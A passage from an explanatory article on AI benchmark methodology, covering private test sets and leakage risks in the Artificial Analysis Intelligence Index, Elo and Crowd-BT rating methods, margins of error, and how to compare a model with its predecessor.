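Full secrecy is clearly better, though, for comparing a new model with an older one. Public tasks favor the newer model because they have had more time to get into its training data.

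### The growing weight of private tests in the Intelligence Index

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines several benchmarks into one number, and the share of it that comes from private tests has tripled since the summer of 2026:

| Version | Released | Private share | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | Before September 2026 | 20% | |
| 4.2 | 4 September 2026 | 40% | Added AA-Briefcase and gave held-out tests more weight |
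| 4.3 | September 2026 | 45% | Added AutomationBench-AA |
| 5.0 | 27 October 2026 | 60% | Added FrontierCode 2.0 and removed three other tests, including GDPval-AA |

Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the share in September, explaining that private tests make it harder for AI labs to game the results. It had planned the change for version 5 but brought part of it forward because models were improving so quickly. Version 4.3 then replaced a banking test with the 657 private tasks of AutomationBench-AA, which Artificial Analysis runs with Zapier.

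The share is still 60% in the current version, 5.0.1. AA-Briefcase, FrontierCode and AA-Omniscience contribute 15 points each, the physics test CritPt 10, and AutomationBench-AA 5.

The 60% covers different degrees of secrecy, because the company counts a test if either its tasks or its answers are held out. In version 4.2, for example, CritPt's solutions were private but its questions were not. A developer who has the questions can hire physicists to solve them, or use a stronger model, and train on the results. This takes more effort than copying an answer key, but a large AI company can easily afford it.

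Moving to private tests might be expected to expose models that had trained for public ones. At first sight, that's what happened. In version 4.3, the best open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run, was 3 points behind the leader. In version 5.0 the best model in this group, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 12 points behind. (Moonshot had not yet released its weights.)

But the details don't support this explanation. According to Artificial Analysis, the gap was widest on HLE-Diamond, where Kimi scored 37% and the leader 68%, and on Terminal-Bench-Science, where Kimi scored 34% and the leader 63%. Both tests are public, so Kimi should have done well on them if its developers had been training for public benchmarks. The new index probably widened the gap because it contains harder scientific and academic questions, and the larger share of private tests may have had little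 to do with it.

### What developers receive during a test

Evaluators usually have to disclose a private test to run it, because most leading models are available only on servers that the developer or a cloud company controls. In an AA-Briefcase run, the evaluator sends those servers the request and the contents of every file that the agent opens. Each effort setting requires another full run, so Artificial Analysis sent the 91 tasks five times to get the five Opus 5 results it published in July.

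Evaluators can ask for *zero data retention*, which means the provider does not routinely store prompts and answers after processing them. ARC Prize Foundation requires this of every company whose models it tests. It still expects some leakage over time, so it calls the tasks used in these tests "semi-private". The foundation also runs a competition on a separate, fully private set that only a few trusted parties can access.

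Since June 2026, customers have not been able to use Anthropic's strongest models with zero data retention. Under *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic stores prompts and outputs from Fable and Mythos models for 30 days. Anthropic says it does this for security, because some attacks become visible only across many requests. Its employees can't read the stored text by default. A small group of reviewers can read it in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags it, and a log records every access. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

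ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5, as *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported, and said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. Artificial Analysis, however, published Fable 5's AA-Briefcase score on 18 June, nine days after the rule took effect. It may have had a special agreement, but its launch article doesn't mention one.

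There is no evidence that Anthropic trained Fable 5.1 on the AA-Briefcase tasks. A reader might suspect that it did, because its servers had processed the tasks by mid-June and the model came out on 1 September with a 122-point gain. But Anthropic says it has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission (Willing, 2026, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*). The benefit would also have been small compared with the damage to its business if customers found out that it trained on their prompts. Anthropic could get most of the same benefit legitimately by training on its own practice tasks.

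Since September, eligible organizations have been able to use Fable 5.1 with zero data retention. Anthropic made this change after talking with more than 100 business customers, many of whom couldn't use the models with sensitive data. It plans to replace the 30-day rule with an arrangement that stores the monitoring data in a cloud account the customer controls. An evaluator could use the same arrangement to protect a test.

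### Judges, hosting companies and task writers

Like the models being tested, the judges receive private material, in their case the criteria they grade. Artificial Analysis divides these criteria among Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, so each receives about a third of the rubric. Depending on where Artificial Analysis runs the judges and on what terms, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google may have had part of the rubric on their servers, while Meta, Alibaba and Moonshot have not.

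Exposing the rubric is more serious than exposing the tasks alone, because the rubric contains the hidden requirements. It's also easier to prevent, because the judges don't have to be the newest models. Artificial Analysis could run open-weight models on its own computers, or use older models that are still available with zero data retention. Opus 4.8 qualifies because Anthropic's 30-day retention rule covers only its Mythos-class models.

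Open-weight models raise a different concern because many customers use them through hosting companies they know little about, sometimes via an *aggregator*, a service that passes each request to one of many hosts. The security company Dragos tested such services by sending about two million prompts containing fake login details. Each set was unique, so if anyone tried to use one, the researchers knew which prompt had leaked. At least three hosts appeared to have leaked customer data, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). In November the aggregator OpenRouter removed three hosts and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, each of which provides access to a particular model at a particular host.

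The incident involved hosting companies, not the services that Anthropic, OpenAI or Google run. But it shows that a promise of zero retention can be false without the customer noticing. An evaluator can avoid the risk by running open-weight models on its own hardware. It could also copy Dragos's method by putting a unique fake login in a project's source files and seeing whether anyone tries it.

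Keeping tasks on a private server does not stop the experts who wrote them from reusing their ideas. Many of these experts could also earn money by writing training data, and at Mercor the same network does both. A consultant who invented a good trap for one project, such as two sales exports that define revenue differently, might well reuse it in another. No filter would catch this, because the wording and the numbers would be new.

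Artificial Analysis says that its task writers come from companies including Google, which also makes some of the models on the leaderboard. There's no sign that this helped Google. At launch, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did worse on AA-Briefcase than their overall Intelligence Index scores suggest. Artificial Analysis doesn't say in its launch article whether the writers may also produce training data. Prohibiting this by contract for a year or two would be sensible, though difficult to enforce.

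### Which safeguards evaluators document

ARC Prize Foundation has published a much more detailed security policy than Artificial Analysis has for AA-Briefcase:

| Safeguard | ARC-AGI (semi-private tasks) | AA-Briefcase |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-retention agreements | Required of all model providers | Not mentioned |
| No web access during the test | Yes | Yes |
| New tasks | New version about once a year | Same number of tasks as at launch; v1.1 changed only how the ratings are fitted |
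| Monitoring of the gap between public and private scores | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Rule against using the test for development | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Outside review of the policy | Three academics | Not mentioned |

The launch article and published methodology for AA-Briefcase don't mention confidentiality agreements, but Artificial Analysis may well have them. If so, publishing their main terms would take little effort and would address the most obvious objection to a private test.

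ARC Prize Foundation has its own conflicts of interest because AI labs are among its donors. It discloses all donations, and its policy gives donors no special access to private tasks. It also favors models from companies with more than $10 million in monthly revenue, reasoning that a company with many paying customers has to build a model that works outside the test. That's a sensible filter against small companies seeking quick publicity, but it's weaker protection against large ones, which have paying customers and a strong interest in benchmark scores.

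Replacing the tasks regularly may be the most practical safeguard, because it limits the damage from every kind of leak. But new tasks are expensive for a benchmark like AA-Briefcase, whose projects took experts months to write. Older models' scores also can't be compared with scores on the new tasks unless the evaluator runs those models again. Artificial Analysis could add one new project at a time and check whether the models rank in the same order on it as on the older four.

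A technical solution may eventually reduce the need to trust retention promises. In August 2026, Google DeepMind described a pilot of "double-blind" evaluation, in which the developer does not see the test and the evaluator does not get the model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes using cryptographically secure environments for this. According to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* (OpenMined), the auditing organization AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute used OpenMined's software to test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI used unreleased prompts from the industry group MLCommons, and the institute used its own.

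Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was a small model and already old by then. Running AA-Briefcase this way would be much harder, since an agent may take up to 500 turns, run its own code and open hundreds of files, and all of this would have to happen inside the protected environment. The judges would have to run there too, or the rubric would still leave that environment.

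## Turning grades into a score with a margin of error

Grading AA-Briefcase produces a pass or fail for every rubric criterion and many verdicts on which of two deliverables is better. Artificial Analysis turns these into one rating per model, such as Fable 5.1's 1,669, and publishes an interval of about 10 points on either side. The source of a margin of error is easiest to see in the rubric pass rate, the simplest component of the rating.

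### The pass rate and its standard error

Suppose a model passes 45% of criteria on average across the 91 tasks. A different 91 tasks of the same kind would give a somewhat different average, even with the same model. The *standard error* estimates the typical size of this random difference:

*standard error = spread of scores between tasks ÷ √(number of tasks)*

The spread here is the standard deviation. Artificial Analysis doesn't publish it, but 25 percentage points is a reasonable assumption for a test whose tasks vary this much in difficulty. The standard error is then 25 ÷ √91, or about 2.6 points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so for the 45% score it runs from about 40% to 50%. Halving the margin would take four times as many tasks, or 364.

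This formula assumes that the tasks are independent, which they aren't, because tasks in the same project share files and context, as Artificial Analysis notes. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the standard error by:

*√(1 + (tasks per project − 1) × correlation)*

The correlation is 0 if a model's results within a project are no more alike than its results across projects, and 1 if they are identical. With about 23 tasks per project, even a weak correlation makes a big difference:

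| Correlation within a project | Standard error | Equivalent number of independent tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 points | 91 |
| 0.05 | 3.8 points | 44 |
| 0.1 | 4.7 points | 29 |
| 0.2 | 6.1 points | 17 |

Nobody has published the correlation for AA-Briefcase, and four projects are too few to estimate it well. The correlation matters for predicting a model's performance on a fifth project, but not for reporting how the model did on these four.

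### Why one run per task hides luck

AA-Briefcase runs each task only once, so the spread in results between tasks also includes random variation from run to run. Most of the other agent tests in the Intelligence Index use three or five attempts per task, according to Artificial Analysis.

Suppose the 25-point spread combines a 20-point spread in how hard the tasks are for the model with a 15-point spread from luck (the squares add up: 400 + 225 = 625). Rerunning the model on the same tasks would typically change its average by about 2.2 points. Five runs per task would lower the standard error only from 2.6 to 2.2, because there would still be only the same 91 tasks. But they would cut the part due to luck from 1.6 to 0.7, and this part matters most when two models do the same tasks.

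Repeated runs also measure reliability, which many customers care about as much as the average. AA-AnalystAgent, a private data-analysis test from Artificial Analysis, gives each model five attempts at 80 questions and counts a question only if all five answers are correct. A model that has a 90% chance of answering any question correctly on each attempt would score about 59%. AA-Briefcase has no equivalent measure, so two models with the same rating could differ a lot in how often they produce something unusable.

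### From comparisons to Elo ratings

A pairwise verdict has no natural scale. It only establishes that one market overview was better than another. The usual way to turn many such verdicts into numbers is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives every competitor a strength. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, write it as:

*P(A beats B) = strength of A ÷ (strength of A + strength of B)*

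A model with strength 2 should therefore beat one with strength 1 in two-thirds of comparisons. Elo ratings put these strengths on a logarithmic scale on which a tenfold difference in strength is worth 400 points. If *D* is A's rating minus B's, then B's strength divided by A's is 10^(−D/400), and the formula becomes:

*P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))*

Applied to some gaps on AA-Briefcase, it gives:

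| Gap | Where it occurred | Implied win probability | Wins per loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 points | Claude Sonnet 5.5 over Fable 5.2, live leaderboard | 54% | 1.2 |
| 85 points | GPT-6 Astra over GPT-5.6 Sol, September | 62% | 1.6 |
| 122 points | Fable 5.1 over Fable 5, September | 67% | 2.0 |
| 146 points | Opus 5 over Fable 5, July | 70% | 2.3 |

A gap of 122 points is a clear advantage, but the older model would still be expected to win one comparison in three.

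With only two models, the rating gap can also be calculated from the win rate. If A wins 67 of 100 comparisons, the gap is 400 × log₁₀(67/33), or 123 points. With dozens of models, software searches for the set of ratings that makes all the observed results most probable, a method called *maximum likelihood*. This method can rank models that were never compared directly. If A beats B two times out of three, and B beats C equally often, the ratings imply that A would beat C about 80% of the time.

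Real verdicts may not be so consistent. A might beat C only 60% of the time, perhaps because C is good at the kind of slides A does badly. The software then fits ratings that compromise between the results, so the gaps may not match the record of any particular pair. If a model wins every comparison, no finite rating is high enough. Chen and colleagues solve this by adding a virtual opponent against which every competitor has one win and one loss.

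A win rate also depends on how the benchmark counts ties. GDPval-AA counts a tie as half a win for each side, so a "67% win rate" could consist of 50% wins, 34% ties and 16% losses. The original GDPval has two headline measures, which Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, lists as wins only and wins plus ties. The same record would score 50% on the first and 84% on the second.

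### Why the order of comparisons shouldn't matter

In chess, the Elo system updates two players' ratings after each game. Suppose two models, A and B, start at 1,000 points and a rating can change by at most 32 points per game. If A wins the first game and B wins the second, B ends up about three points ahead, although each has won once. Recent results count for more, which makes sense for a chess player who is improving but not for a model whose 91 submissions are already finished.

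Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports that Elo rankings depended heavily on how users configured the system, whereas Bradley–Terry has no such settings. *Ranking Unraveled*, a comparison of ranking methods for language models, also describes inconsistent results from Elo. Artificial Analysis avoids the problem by fitting all the comparisons together. Its "Elo" is a Bradley–Terry-type rating on the scale used in chess.

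The choice of opponents still affects how precise the ratings are. In GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis first spreads comparisons evenly across tasks, judges and opponents, then concentrates on pairs of models with similar ratings. This is efficient because predictable results add little information. A comparison between equally rated models provides about 16 times as much statistical information as one between models 720 points apart, such as Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash at launch. The drawback is that estimates of large gaps depend mostly on chains of comparisons between similarly rated models, and less on direct comparisons.

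### Allowing for unreliable judges

Bradley–Terry treats every verdict as equally trustworthy. *Crowd-BT*, which Chen and colleagues developed for ranking documents with paid online workers, adds a reliability *q* for each judge, defined as the probability that the judge agrees with the true preference:

*P(judge prefers A) = q × P(A beats B) + (1 − q) × P(B beats A)*

If *q* is 1, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. If *q* is 0.5, the verdicts are no better than coin flips and have no effect on the ratings. If *q* is 0, the judge is always wrong, so the model reverses every verdict.

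Suppose a judge prefers A in 67% of comparisons. If the judge is perfectly reliable, A's lead is 123 points. If the judge's reliability is 0.9, some of B's wins are probably mistakes, so A's true win probability is about 71% and its lead is 158 points. Allowing for mistakes also makes the ratings less sensitive to upsets. A judge with a reliability of 0.9 would prefer a far worse deliverable about 10% of the time, so one upset doesn't bring the two ratings much closer together.

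Artificial Analysis switched to Crowd-BT in autumn 2026. The switch was the only change in AA-Briefcase v1.1, while GDPval-AA v2.1 also changed the model that fixes its scale. In both cases, Artificial Analysis reports that the order of the ratings stayed largely the same but the ratings themselves moved. Ratings from before and after the switch therefore can't be compared directly.

The switch also means that, in v1.1, the win probabilities in the table above describe an ideal judge's verdicts. With a reliability of 0.9, a newer model with a 122-point lead would win about 63% of actual verdicts instead of 67%.

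The original version of Crowd-BT gives each judge a separate reliability value, so a careless judge has less influence. Artificial Analysis describes fitting a value for each part of the AA-Briefcase grading, which suggests that the three judges share one value within each part. If so, the method corrects for average noise but gives the least reliable judge as much influence as the most reliable.

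Crowd-BT also can't correct a systematic bias. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues, 2019) points out that Crowd-BT treats a judge who always picks the item on the left as a random one and gets no information from that judge's answers. Favoritism toward a model family is probably harder to handle, because a judge can be accurate in most comparisons and biased in a few. The paper proposes a model that estimates how strongly each judge responds to irrelevant features, such as an item's position on the screen, and found that it ranked items more accurately. For AI judges, an obvious feature to add would be whether an item comes from the judge's own model family.

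### How three grades become one rating

AA-Briefcase compares models directly on analytical quality and presentation, but its rubric produces pass rates. Artificial Analysis puts all three on the same scale by converting rubric results into *synthetic matches*. The software compares two models' rubric results and picks a winner by a fixed rule, without a judge. It then fits ratings to these matches as it does to real ones.

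The methodology doesn't give the exact rule, and this could matter a lot. Imagine a test with 20 criteria per task on which Model A passes 60% of criteria and Model B passes 57%. Model A beats B by one criterion on 80% of the tasks and loses by one on the rest. There are at least two reasonable ways to turn this into matches:

| What counts as a match | Model A's score in the matches | Rating gap |
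|---|---|---|
| Each task, won by the model that passes more criteria | 80% | 241 points |
| Each criterion, with a tie if both models pass or both fail | 51.5% | 10 points |

Both rules use the same grades, but the rating gap is over 20 times as large when models are matched by task as when they are matched by criterion. Matching by task rewards a model for being consistently slightly better, while matching by criterion preserves the size of the difference. Readers can't convert a rating gap back into a difference in pass rates unless they know which rule was used.

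The weights of the three parts of AA-Briefcase are also unclear. Artificial Analysis says only that a maximum-likelihood method aggregates them, whereas it says that the overall rating for Code2Video-AA, a test of short product videos, is the plain average of five separate ratings. If the three parts of AA-Briefcase had equal weight, a model that led by 200 points on the rubric and 200 on analysis but trailed by 34 on presentation would lead by 122 points overall. The formula would turn this lead into a 67% win probability, although the model would win 76% of matches on the rubric and on analysis, and 45% on presentation.

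A gap in the merged rating isn't a literal win rate, because no judge compares two complete AA-Briefcase deliverables and decides which one a client should prefer overall. The 67% is still useful for judging whether a lead is large or small, but it doesn't mean that Fable 5.1 beats Fable 5 on two-thirds of tasks. A customer who mainly needs correct figures would learn more from the rubric results alone.

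### What sets the zero point

Pairwise results determine only the gaps between models. Chen and colleagues note that adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Evaluators therefore choose an *anchor*, a competitor with a fixed rating, and rate the others relative to it. AA-Briefcase fixes GPT-5.5 at medium effort at 1,000, so Sonnet 5.5's score of 1,811 means only that it is 811 points above GPT-5.5 (medium).

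In June 2026, version 2 of GDPval-AA changed its anchor by setting human performance at 1,000, and Artificial Analysis reported 1,818 for Fable 5. Taken literally, an 818-point lead means that Fable 5 would beat a professional 99% of the time. That is hard to believe, because the best score on the original GDPval four months earlier was 74%, even with ties included. Fable 5 was a newer model, which may explain part of the difference, but the 99% also depends on AI judges and on the assumption that one formula holds across a very large gap in scores.

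In September, Artificial Analysis re-anchored both tests to make the ratings more stable as new models join. GDPval-AA v2.1 now fixes the rating of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (max effort) at 1,600. This is sensible, because a shorter chain of comparisons connects the leading models to an anchor rated close to them. But the scale no longer refers explicitly to human work, so a reader who remembers that 1,000 meant "human" could easily misread it.

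The anchor also has to be an exact model version. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* lists "DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017", released in October, at 1,746, which is 146 points above the anchor, a model with almost the same name.

Fable 5.1 is rated 1,767 on GDPval-AA and 1,669 on AA-Briefcase. The two scales have different zero points, so the higher rating on GDPval-AA doesn't mean that the model is better at GDPval's tasks.

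Ratings also depend on the *pool*, the set of models being compared. When a new model joins, its results enter the same calculation, so the ratings of older models can change even though their work hasn't. An older model's rating will rise slightly if it does unusually well against the new model and fall if it does unusually badly. A rating should therefore come with the name of its anchor, the benchmark version and the date.

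### From Elo to index points

Most of the nine tests in the Intelligence Index report percentages, so Artificial Analysis converts the AA-Briefcase rating to a number between 0 and 1:

*normalized score = clamp((Elo − 500) ÷ 2000)*

"Clamp" means that anything below 0 becomes 0 and anything above 1 becomes 1. A rating of 500 or less therefore earns nothing, and a rating of 2,500 or more earns full marks. AA-Briefcase has a weight of 15%, so it can contribute up to 15 of the index's 100 points. The latest two Fable models work out as follows:

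| Model | Rating | Normalized score | Index points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 1,669 | 0.5845 | 8.77 |
| Fable 5.2 | 1,781 | 0.6405 | 9.61 |
| Difference | 112 | 0.0560 | 0.84 |

The newer model's 112-point gain adds about 0.84 points to its index score. In general, one index point takes about 133 Elo points.

The 2,000-point range in the formula is a judgment call, but it affects the index as much as the weight does. If the range were 1,000 points, the same gain would be worth 1.68 index points. With the current range, the 158 Elo points between the first and fifteenth entries on the leaderboard are worth only 1.2 index points. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 31-point deficit on HLE-Diamond cost it 3.1 index points, although that test has a weight of only 10%. AA-Briefcase therefore has less influence on the order of the top models than its 15% weight suggests.

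The 0.84 is also approximate, because the index doesn't use the live leaderboard ratings. Artificial Analysis freezes each model's rating when it adds the model to the index. Raschka (2026) warns that the published rating can change afterward, so a total recalculated from the website may not match the official one. Freezing keeps old index scores from changing whenever a new model appears, but it also means two frozen ratings can come from different pools. If the older model's live rating has drifted by 20 points since the freeze, the calculated gain would be off by 0.15 index points.

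### What the published intervals cover

The top 15 entries on AA-Briefcase have intervals of 7 to 12 points on either side of their scores. Artificial Analysis doesn't explain how it calculates these intervals or state their confidence level. For GDPval-AA, it specifies 95% intervals from a *sandwich estimator*, which measures uncertainty partly from how widely the actual results scatter around the statistical model's predictions. For Code2Video-AA, it says the intervals reflect the sampling of comparisons but not variation across tasks or repeated runs.

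A rough calculation suggests that the AA-Briefcase intervals are similarly limited. For two evenly matched models, one percentage point of win rate is worth about 7 Elo points, so a margin of 10 Elo points is about 1.4 percentage points. For a 95% interval that accounted for the choice of tasks to be this narrow, a model's win rate could vary by only about 7 percentage points from task to task, which seems far too little for tasks as different as a financial model and a design mock-up. If the spread were 25 percentage points, the margin would be about 36 Elo points, even before allowing for the four projects. Averaging three kinds of grades would reduce this somewhat, but probably not to 10.

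About 4,600 independent comparisons, or roughly 50 for each of a model's 91 submissions, would produce a 10-point margin. They would show quite precisely how good a particular market overview is, but not what the model would write on a second attempt or for a different company.

| Source of uncertainty | In the AA-Briefcase interval? |
|---|---|
| Which comparisons the software happened to sample | Almost certainly |
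| Random mistakes by judges | Probably, at least in part |
| Luck in the single run of each task | Probably not |
| The choice of 91 tasks and four projects | Probably not |
| Preferences that all the judges share | No |
| The weights and the rule for synthetic matches | No |

GDPval-AA's intervals are wider than AA-Briefcase's, at 18 to 27 points for its top 15 entries, even though it has more tasks (220). The difference could come from the number of comparisons, the method of calculation, or both, so it isn't evidence that AA-Briefcase is the more precise test.

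Even these limited intervals leave the rankings uncertain. Arena now publishes a *rank spread* beside each model's rank, showing the best and worst positions consistent with all the models' intervals. If we apply the same idea to AA-Briefcase, Sonnet 5.5 could be first or second, and Opus 5.5 could be anywhere from first to third. On GDPval-AA, Opus 5.5 ranks first, but its spread runs from first to sixth.

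Artificial Analysis could learn a lot about the missing uncertainty without rerunning any model. It could refit the ratings four times, leaving out a different project each time, and publish how much each model's rating changes. If Fable 5.2's lead over Fable 5.1 stayed near 112 points in all four refits, readers could be much more confident that the lead would hold on a new project. If the lead ranged from 40 to 180 points, the published margin of about 10 points would be far too narrow.

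## Comparing a model with its predecessor

To judge whether a new release is better than its predecessor, a reader needs the margin of error of the difference between the two models, not just the interval around one model's rating. That margin depends mostly on how the evaluator set up the comparison.

### A fair comparison, step by step

To isolate the effect of the new model, an evaluator should:

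1. Use the same tasks in the same version of the benchmark. If some tasks have changed, both models need new scores.
2. Keep the harness, tools and limits the same, and have the same judges grade both models' work.
3. Match the effort setting or the cost per task, and state which.
4. Run both models again, several times per task and in the same period. A stored score from the older model's launch may reflect different safeguards or an earlier version of the harness.
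5. Subtract the older model's score from the newer model's on each task, average the differences, and calculate the standard error from their spread.

Published comparisons rarely include all five steps. Outsiders can't do the last step on AA-Briefcase because Artificial Analysis doesn't publish scores for individual tasks. It could publish the 91 score differences between two models without task descriptions, and this would reveal almost nothing about the tasks.

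Comparing two models at the same effort setting can give a different impression from comparing them at a similar cost. Artificial Analysis reported that Fable 5.1 at max effort scored 66 on the Intelligence Index on 1 September, four points more than Fable 5, and cost 20% more per task ($3.76 instead of $3.14). At xhigh effort, Fable 5.1 scored 65, three points more than Fable 5 at max, and cost 13% less ($2.72).

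Price changes also complicate the comparison. Anthropic had cut the price of reading cached text by 75%, and without that cut, Fable 5.1 would have cost about $5.16 per task at max effort. Customers should compare costs, but researchers who want to know whether the model itself became more efficient should compare tokens. Fable 5.1 wrote about 1.7 times as many tokens as Fable 5.

### Why task-by-task differences matter

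Tasks usually differ from one another much more than two generations of a model do. Imagine a test with five tasks, from an easy summary to a hard valuation:

| Task | Older model | Newer model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 84% | +4 |
| 2 | 62% | 68% | +6 |
| 3 | 45% | 48% | +3 |
| 4 | 30% | 36% | +6 |
| 5 | 18% | 21% | +3 |
| **Average** | **47%** | **51.4%** | **+4.4** |

The newer model did better on every task, and the average difference has a standard error of only 0.7 points. Each model's average has a standard error of about 11 points, so the gain would look like noise to someone who saw only the bottom row. Subtracting the scores task by task, which is called a *paired* comparison, removes the effect of task difficulty that both models share.

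Real results are less tidy, because a new model usually does worse on some tasks. How much pairing helps depends on the correlation between the two models' scores, which is high if they find the same tasks hard. If both models' scores have the same spread, the formula is:

*standard error of the difference = spread × √(2 × (1 − correlation)) ÷ √(number of tasks)*

Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 passed 66.1% of AA-Briefcase's rubric criteria and Fable 5.1 passed 61.5%, a gain of 4.6 points. Neither Anthropic nor Artificial Analysis gives the spread or the correlation. The table below assumes a spread of 25 points, 91 independent tasks, and pass rates that are averages over tasks:

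| Assumed correlation | Standard error of the difference | Size of the gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (equivalent to an unpaired comparison) | 3.7 points | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.6 points | 1.8 |
| 0.8 | 1.7 points | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 points | 3.9 |

The scores of two equally good models would differ by at least 1.2 standard errors in about one in five comparisons, but by at least 2.8 in only about one in 180. The same 4.6-point difference can therefore be weak or strong evidence, depending on a correlation that nobody has published.

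A correlation of 0.8 may be too optimistic for AA-Briefcase, because each model does each task only once. Luck in one model's run is independent of luck in the other's, so subtracting their scores doesn't remove it. On APEX-Agents, Vidgen and colleagues ran every agent eight times per task and found that an agent's scores on the same task had an average standard deviation of 14 points. If the 25-point spread again combines 20 points of task difficulty with 15 points of luck, the correlation can't exceed 0.64, even if the same tasks are hard for both models, and the gain is at most 2.1 standard errors. Repeated runs make pairing more effective. With five runs per task, the correlation could reach 0.9 and the same gain could be more than four standard errors.

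Pairing also can't make up for having only four projects. If two models were equally good, there would be a one-in-eight chance that one of them came out ahead on all four.

For benchmarks that record only a pass or fail per task, researchers can use *McNemar's test*, which ignores tasks that both models passed or both failed. Suppose two models attempt the same 480 tasks. The newer one passes 40 that the older one fails, and the older one passes 18 that the newer one fails. Their scores differ by 22 tasks, or 4.6 percentage points. If the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 40 to 18 would occur less than 1% of the time.

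Vidgen and colleagues used this test for the original APEX-Agents results. GPT-5.2 scored 23.0% (95% interval 19.8–26.2%) and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 18.4% (15.5–21.3%), also a gap of 4.6 points. Although the intervals overlap, the difference was significant in the paired test, even after a correction for testing many pairs of models. The one-point difference between GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash was not significant. Overlapping intervals are therefore a poor reason to dismiss a gain when both models did the same tasks.

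### The same models on different dates

Opus 5 was the best model on AA-Briefcase in July, with a rating of 1,720. Its rating has since fallen to 1,653:

| Model | 24 July | 1 September | Anthropic's page for Fable 5.2 (v1.1) | Live leaderboard (v1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 1,574 | 1,572 (implied) | Not listed | Not in the top 15 |
| Opus 5 | 1,720 | 1,685 | Not listed | 1,653 |
| Fable 5.1 | Not released | 1,694 | 1,669 | 1,669 |
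| Opus 5.5 | Not released | Not released | 1,800 | 1,796 |
| Fable 5.2 | Not released | Not released | 1,785 | 1,781 |

Fable 5's September rating is calculated by subtracting Fable 5.1's 122-point lead over it from Fable 5.1's rating. By this calculation, Opus 5's lead over Fable 5 shrank from 146 points in July to 113 in September, which lowers its implied win probability from 70% to 66%. Both months' ratings support the conclusion that Opus 5 is better, but its lead changed by 33 points, far more than the published margins of about 10 points.

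Artificial Analysis has documented several changes that could affect the ratings:

| Part of the method | Change | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Pool of models | New models joined, including Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | As models came out |
| Sampling of comparisons | "Improved", without details | Announced 4 September |
| Anchor | Scale re-anchored; the later switch to Crowd-BT left GPT-5.5 (medium) at 1,000 | Announced 4 September |
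| Pairwise judges | Updated to newer models; rubric judges unchanged | September |
| Fitting | Switched to Crowd-BT | September |

None of these clearly accounts for Opus 5's first drop, of 35 points, which appeared before Artificial Analysis announced any change to AA-Briefcase. The company had updated its graders on 6 August, but Artificial Analysis (2026) mentions only other tests in connection with that update. Artificial Analysis doesn't state whether the sampling and anchor it announced on 4 September already applied to the figures published three days earlier. A new anchor couldn't fully explain the drop, because it moves every rating by the same amount and Fable 5 lost only 2 points. Opus 5 fell on both components that judges compare directly, from 2,016 to 1,980 on analytical quality and from 1,628 to 1,572 on presentation, and the September articles give no reason for these declines.

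The cause of Opus 5's second drop, of 32 points, can't be isolated because the judges, the fitting method and the pool all changed, and the sampling and anchor may have changed too. Fable 5.1 lost 25 points over the same period. Scores shift slightly even within v1.1. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 are each four points lower on the live leaderboard than on Anthropic's page.

Ratings on GDPval-AA have moved even more. Opus 5 went from 1,861 in July, according to Artificial Analysis, to 1,824 on 1 September. Fable 5 had 1,818 in June, but Fable 5.1's September rating and its 130-point lead imply only 1,723 for the older model. Anyone who takes two ratings from different dates can therefore get the size of a gain badly wrong, or even its direction:

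| Comparison | Ratings from different dates | Ratings from the same date |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on AA-Briefcase | 1,694 (September) − 1,720 (July) = −26 | +9 |
| Fable 5.2 and Fable 5.1 on AA-Briefcase | 1,781 (live) − 1,694 (September) = +87 | +112 |
| Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 on GDPval-AA | 1,853 (September) − 1,818 (June) = +35 | +130 |

For the same reason, the total gain from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 is uncertain. Adding the two steps gives 122 + 112 = 234 points, but the first step was measured before the switch to Crowd-BT. A v1.1 rating for Fable 5 would give a better estimate.

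Scores on the Intelligence Index are even harder to compare over time, because the tests change. Fable 5.1 had 66 points on 1 September, but Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5* later listed it at 53, and Opus 5 went from 63 to 51. Fable 5.2 has 65, so it would look slightly worse than Fable 5.1 if compared with the original 66. Costs are hard to compare for the same reason. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives a cost of $26.54 per index task, seven times what Fable 5.1 cost in September, but the two figures cover different sets of tasks. Raschka therefore records the date and index version of every score he collects.

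### How the choice of measure changes the winner

Even on one date and one version of a test, two measures can disagree about which model is better. Anthropic's page gives two AA-Briefcase results for each of five models, all at their highest available effort:

| Model | Rubric criteria passed | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 66.1% | 1,785 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 61.8% | 1,611 |
| Fable 5.1 | 61.5% | 1,669 |
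| Opus 5.5 | 61.2% | 1,800 |
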